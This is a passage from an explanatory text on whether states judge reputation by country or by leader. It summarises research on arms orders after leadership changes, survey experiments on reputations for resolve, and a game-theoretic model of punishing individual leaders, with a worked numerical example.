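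Myanmar seems to fit. After the army seized power in February 2021, the country kept receiving weapons from Russia, China and Singapore, and smaller amounts from India and Thailand. But the main trade register shows no further supplies from Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea or Vietnam, all of which had sold it weapons in the previous five years.

In data on pairs of countries from 1950 to 2022, Mehrl found no consistent sign that a change of leader reduced arms orders from existing suppliers, even in autocracies where one person held most of the power. He counted new orders because deliveries can arrive years after a government has agreed to them. One possible reason for the result is that suppliers provide weapons to gain influence, which may matter more to them when a leader is new. The result shows that uncertainty about a partner need not lead states to withdraw cooperation, though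 it doesn't prove that suppliers trusted the new leaders.

Other relationships seem more sensitive to a change of leader. Mehrl's review of earlier research links new leaders to departures from alliances and changes of trading partner, but also to the end of wars and trade disputes.

### Does a reputation belong to the country or the leader?

Renshon and colleagues tested how much of a state's record people carry over to its next leader. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In August 2014, 1,804 participants read about a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B". The researchers randomly varied four details:

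- whether A had stood firm or backed down in both of its last two crises with B
- whether A's current leader or the previous one had been in charge during those crises
- whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy
- whether A was stronger than B, weaker or about equal.

Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time. In February 2015, another 3,177 people read a much more detailed account of a confrontation between the United States and Iran, with similar variations in Iran's history and leadership.

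Past behaviour had a large effect. Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 80% if it had done so before and 35% if it had backed down. For Iran, the figures were 66% and 32%. The next table uses the paper's regression results to split this effect, in percentage points, into the part that remained under a new leader, which is attributable to the country, and the extra part that appeared only when the same leader was still in office.

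| Scenario | Leader's control over policy | Country's part | Leader's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries A and B | Low | 39 | 16 |
| Countries A and B | High | 28 | 24 |
| Iran | Low | 31 | 5 |
| Iran | High | 28 | 11 |

Averaged over both levels of control, the leader's part was about half as large as the country's in the first experiment and about a quarter as large in the second. The paper's summary gives "about half" for both experiments. In both, the leader's part was larger when the leader had more control, as the researchers predicted.

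When the leader changed, the participants gave the old record less weight but still used it. Between 54% and 86% of the record's effect survived, depending on the scenario. This is a sensible response to a known change. A learning agent can respond similarly by discounting its old observations once, on the day its partner changes, by an amount that depends on how much is likely to be different. The experiments can't show whether the participants discounted the record by the right amount, because the imaginary countries had no real policy to compare with their answers.

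Renshon and colleagues told participants how much control each leader had, which foreign observers usually have to work out. They expect officials to draw the distinction more carefully than the public does, but they didn't test any officials. Participants also tended to see a country as more autocratic if it had stood firm or kept the same leader. The researchers argue that this tendency is too weak to explain effects as large as the ones they found.

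Lupton's *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* gives leaders a larger role. She concludes that these reputations depend mainly on a leader's own statements and actions, even after accounting for characteristics of the state, and that they are hard to change once formed. If she is right, a leader who bluffs in the first year may still seem hawkish long after becoming willing to cooperate.

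### Punishing the leader instead of the country

States can retaliate against a particular leader rather than the whole country. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, studied a version of the grim trigger that applies to one leader only. Two leaders play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for their countries. Each cooperates unless one of the two current leaders has ever defected against a cooperating opponent. After each round, citizens can replace their leader, which lowers their payoff by $K$. Under the strategy, they replace a leader who has defected in this way, and cooperation then restarts.

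Leaders also value staying in office, at $\Psi$ points a round. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the arrangement is stable when

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-R+\Psi} \qquad \text{and} \qquad K \leq (R-P)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The first condition deters leaders from defecting, because a leader who defects gains $T-R$ once but loses the benefits of office in every later round. The second gives citizens a reason to replace that leader, since a new one brings them $R$ instead of $P$ in each later round.

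With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an office worth 10 points a round, leaders will cooperate if $\delta$ is at least 1/6, whereas the ordinary grim trigger requires 1/2. But citizens will give up at most 0.4 points to remove a leader when $\delta$ is 1/6, compared with 18 when it is 0.9. Targeting the leader therefore helps impatient states only if replacing a leader takes very few points. If it takes more than citizens will give up, the punishment lasts until the leader leaves office for some other reason.

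McGillivray and Smith use Jordan as an example. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions against Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed. They apparently judged the new king separately from his father. But they may also have feared that Jordan would become unstable without help, so the case illustrates the theory but is a weak test of it.

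For this kind of punishment to work, observers have to know a good deal:

- **Who was responsible.** The model assumes that each leader alone decides policy, and McGillivray and Smith acknowledge that it's often hard to say who does. If a party or an army made the decision, a new leader may simply continue it. Renshon and colleagues' participants still held the record partly against leaders with "very little" control.
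- **Whether anyone defected.** A partner that mistakes an accident for cheating will demand the removal of an innocent leader. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* extends the theory to a setting with noise, where leaders who are easy to replace can still commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation.
- **When the punishment will end.** Citizens need to know this in advance. A Hoover Institution essay based on the same research argues that they have less reason to remove a leader if they don't know that the threats depend on who is in office.

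The fresh start also tempts citizens to let their leader cheat and then blame the leader, much as a firm might blame an update for its AI agent's behaviour. If citizens lose 1 point by replacing a leader who defects, they get 5 − 1 = 4 points in that round instead of 3, and cooperation resumes in the next. The leader's desire to keep the job prevents this in the model. If citizens could secretly compensate leaders for losing office, other states would have no reason to trust a newcomer.

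### Beliefs and cases missing from the record

Historical data show what states did after a change of leader, but seldom what anyone believed about it. Officials rarely write down assumptions they all share. In 1977 Snyder and Diesing, whom Renshon and colleagues cite, found a great deal of evidence that leaders worry about their own reputations, but little that they judge opponents by how those opponents behaved in past crises. Past behaviour may matter less than leaders fear, or leaders may have thought their judgements too obvious to record. When a rival state provokes a new leader, its files may not show whether it expected betrayal, wanted information or saw a chance for gain.

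The disputes in the data are also a selected group. A rival that believes a new leader is tough may avoid a challenge altogether, so when a reputation deters rivals, there is no dispute to study. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, call this strategic censoring and warn that it systematically hides the harm done by a bad reputation.

Leaders also don't change at random. Voters may choose a hawk because a rivalry is already getting worse, in which case the rival's next challenge would have happened under the old leader too. *Peace through Insecurity*, a study of leaders from 1919 to 1992, treats the influence as running both ways, since the risk of losing office can affect whether a leader starts a crisis, and a crisis can affect whether the leader stays in office. Leaders' deaths from natural causes are closer to random. Researchers could compare how rivals behaved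 just before and after such deaths, but they would still need evidence of what the rivals expected from the successor.
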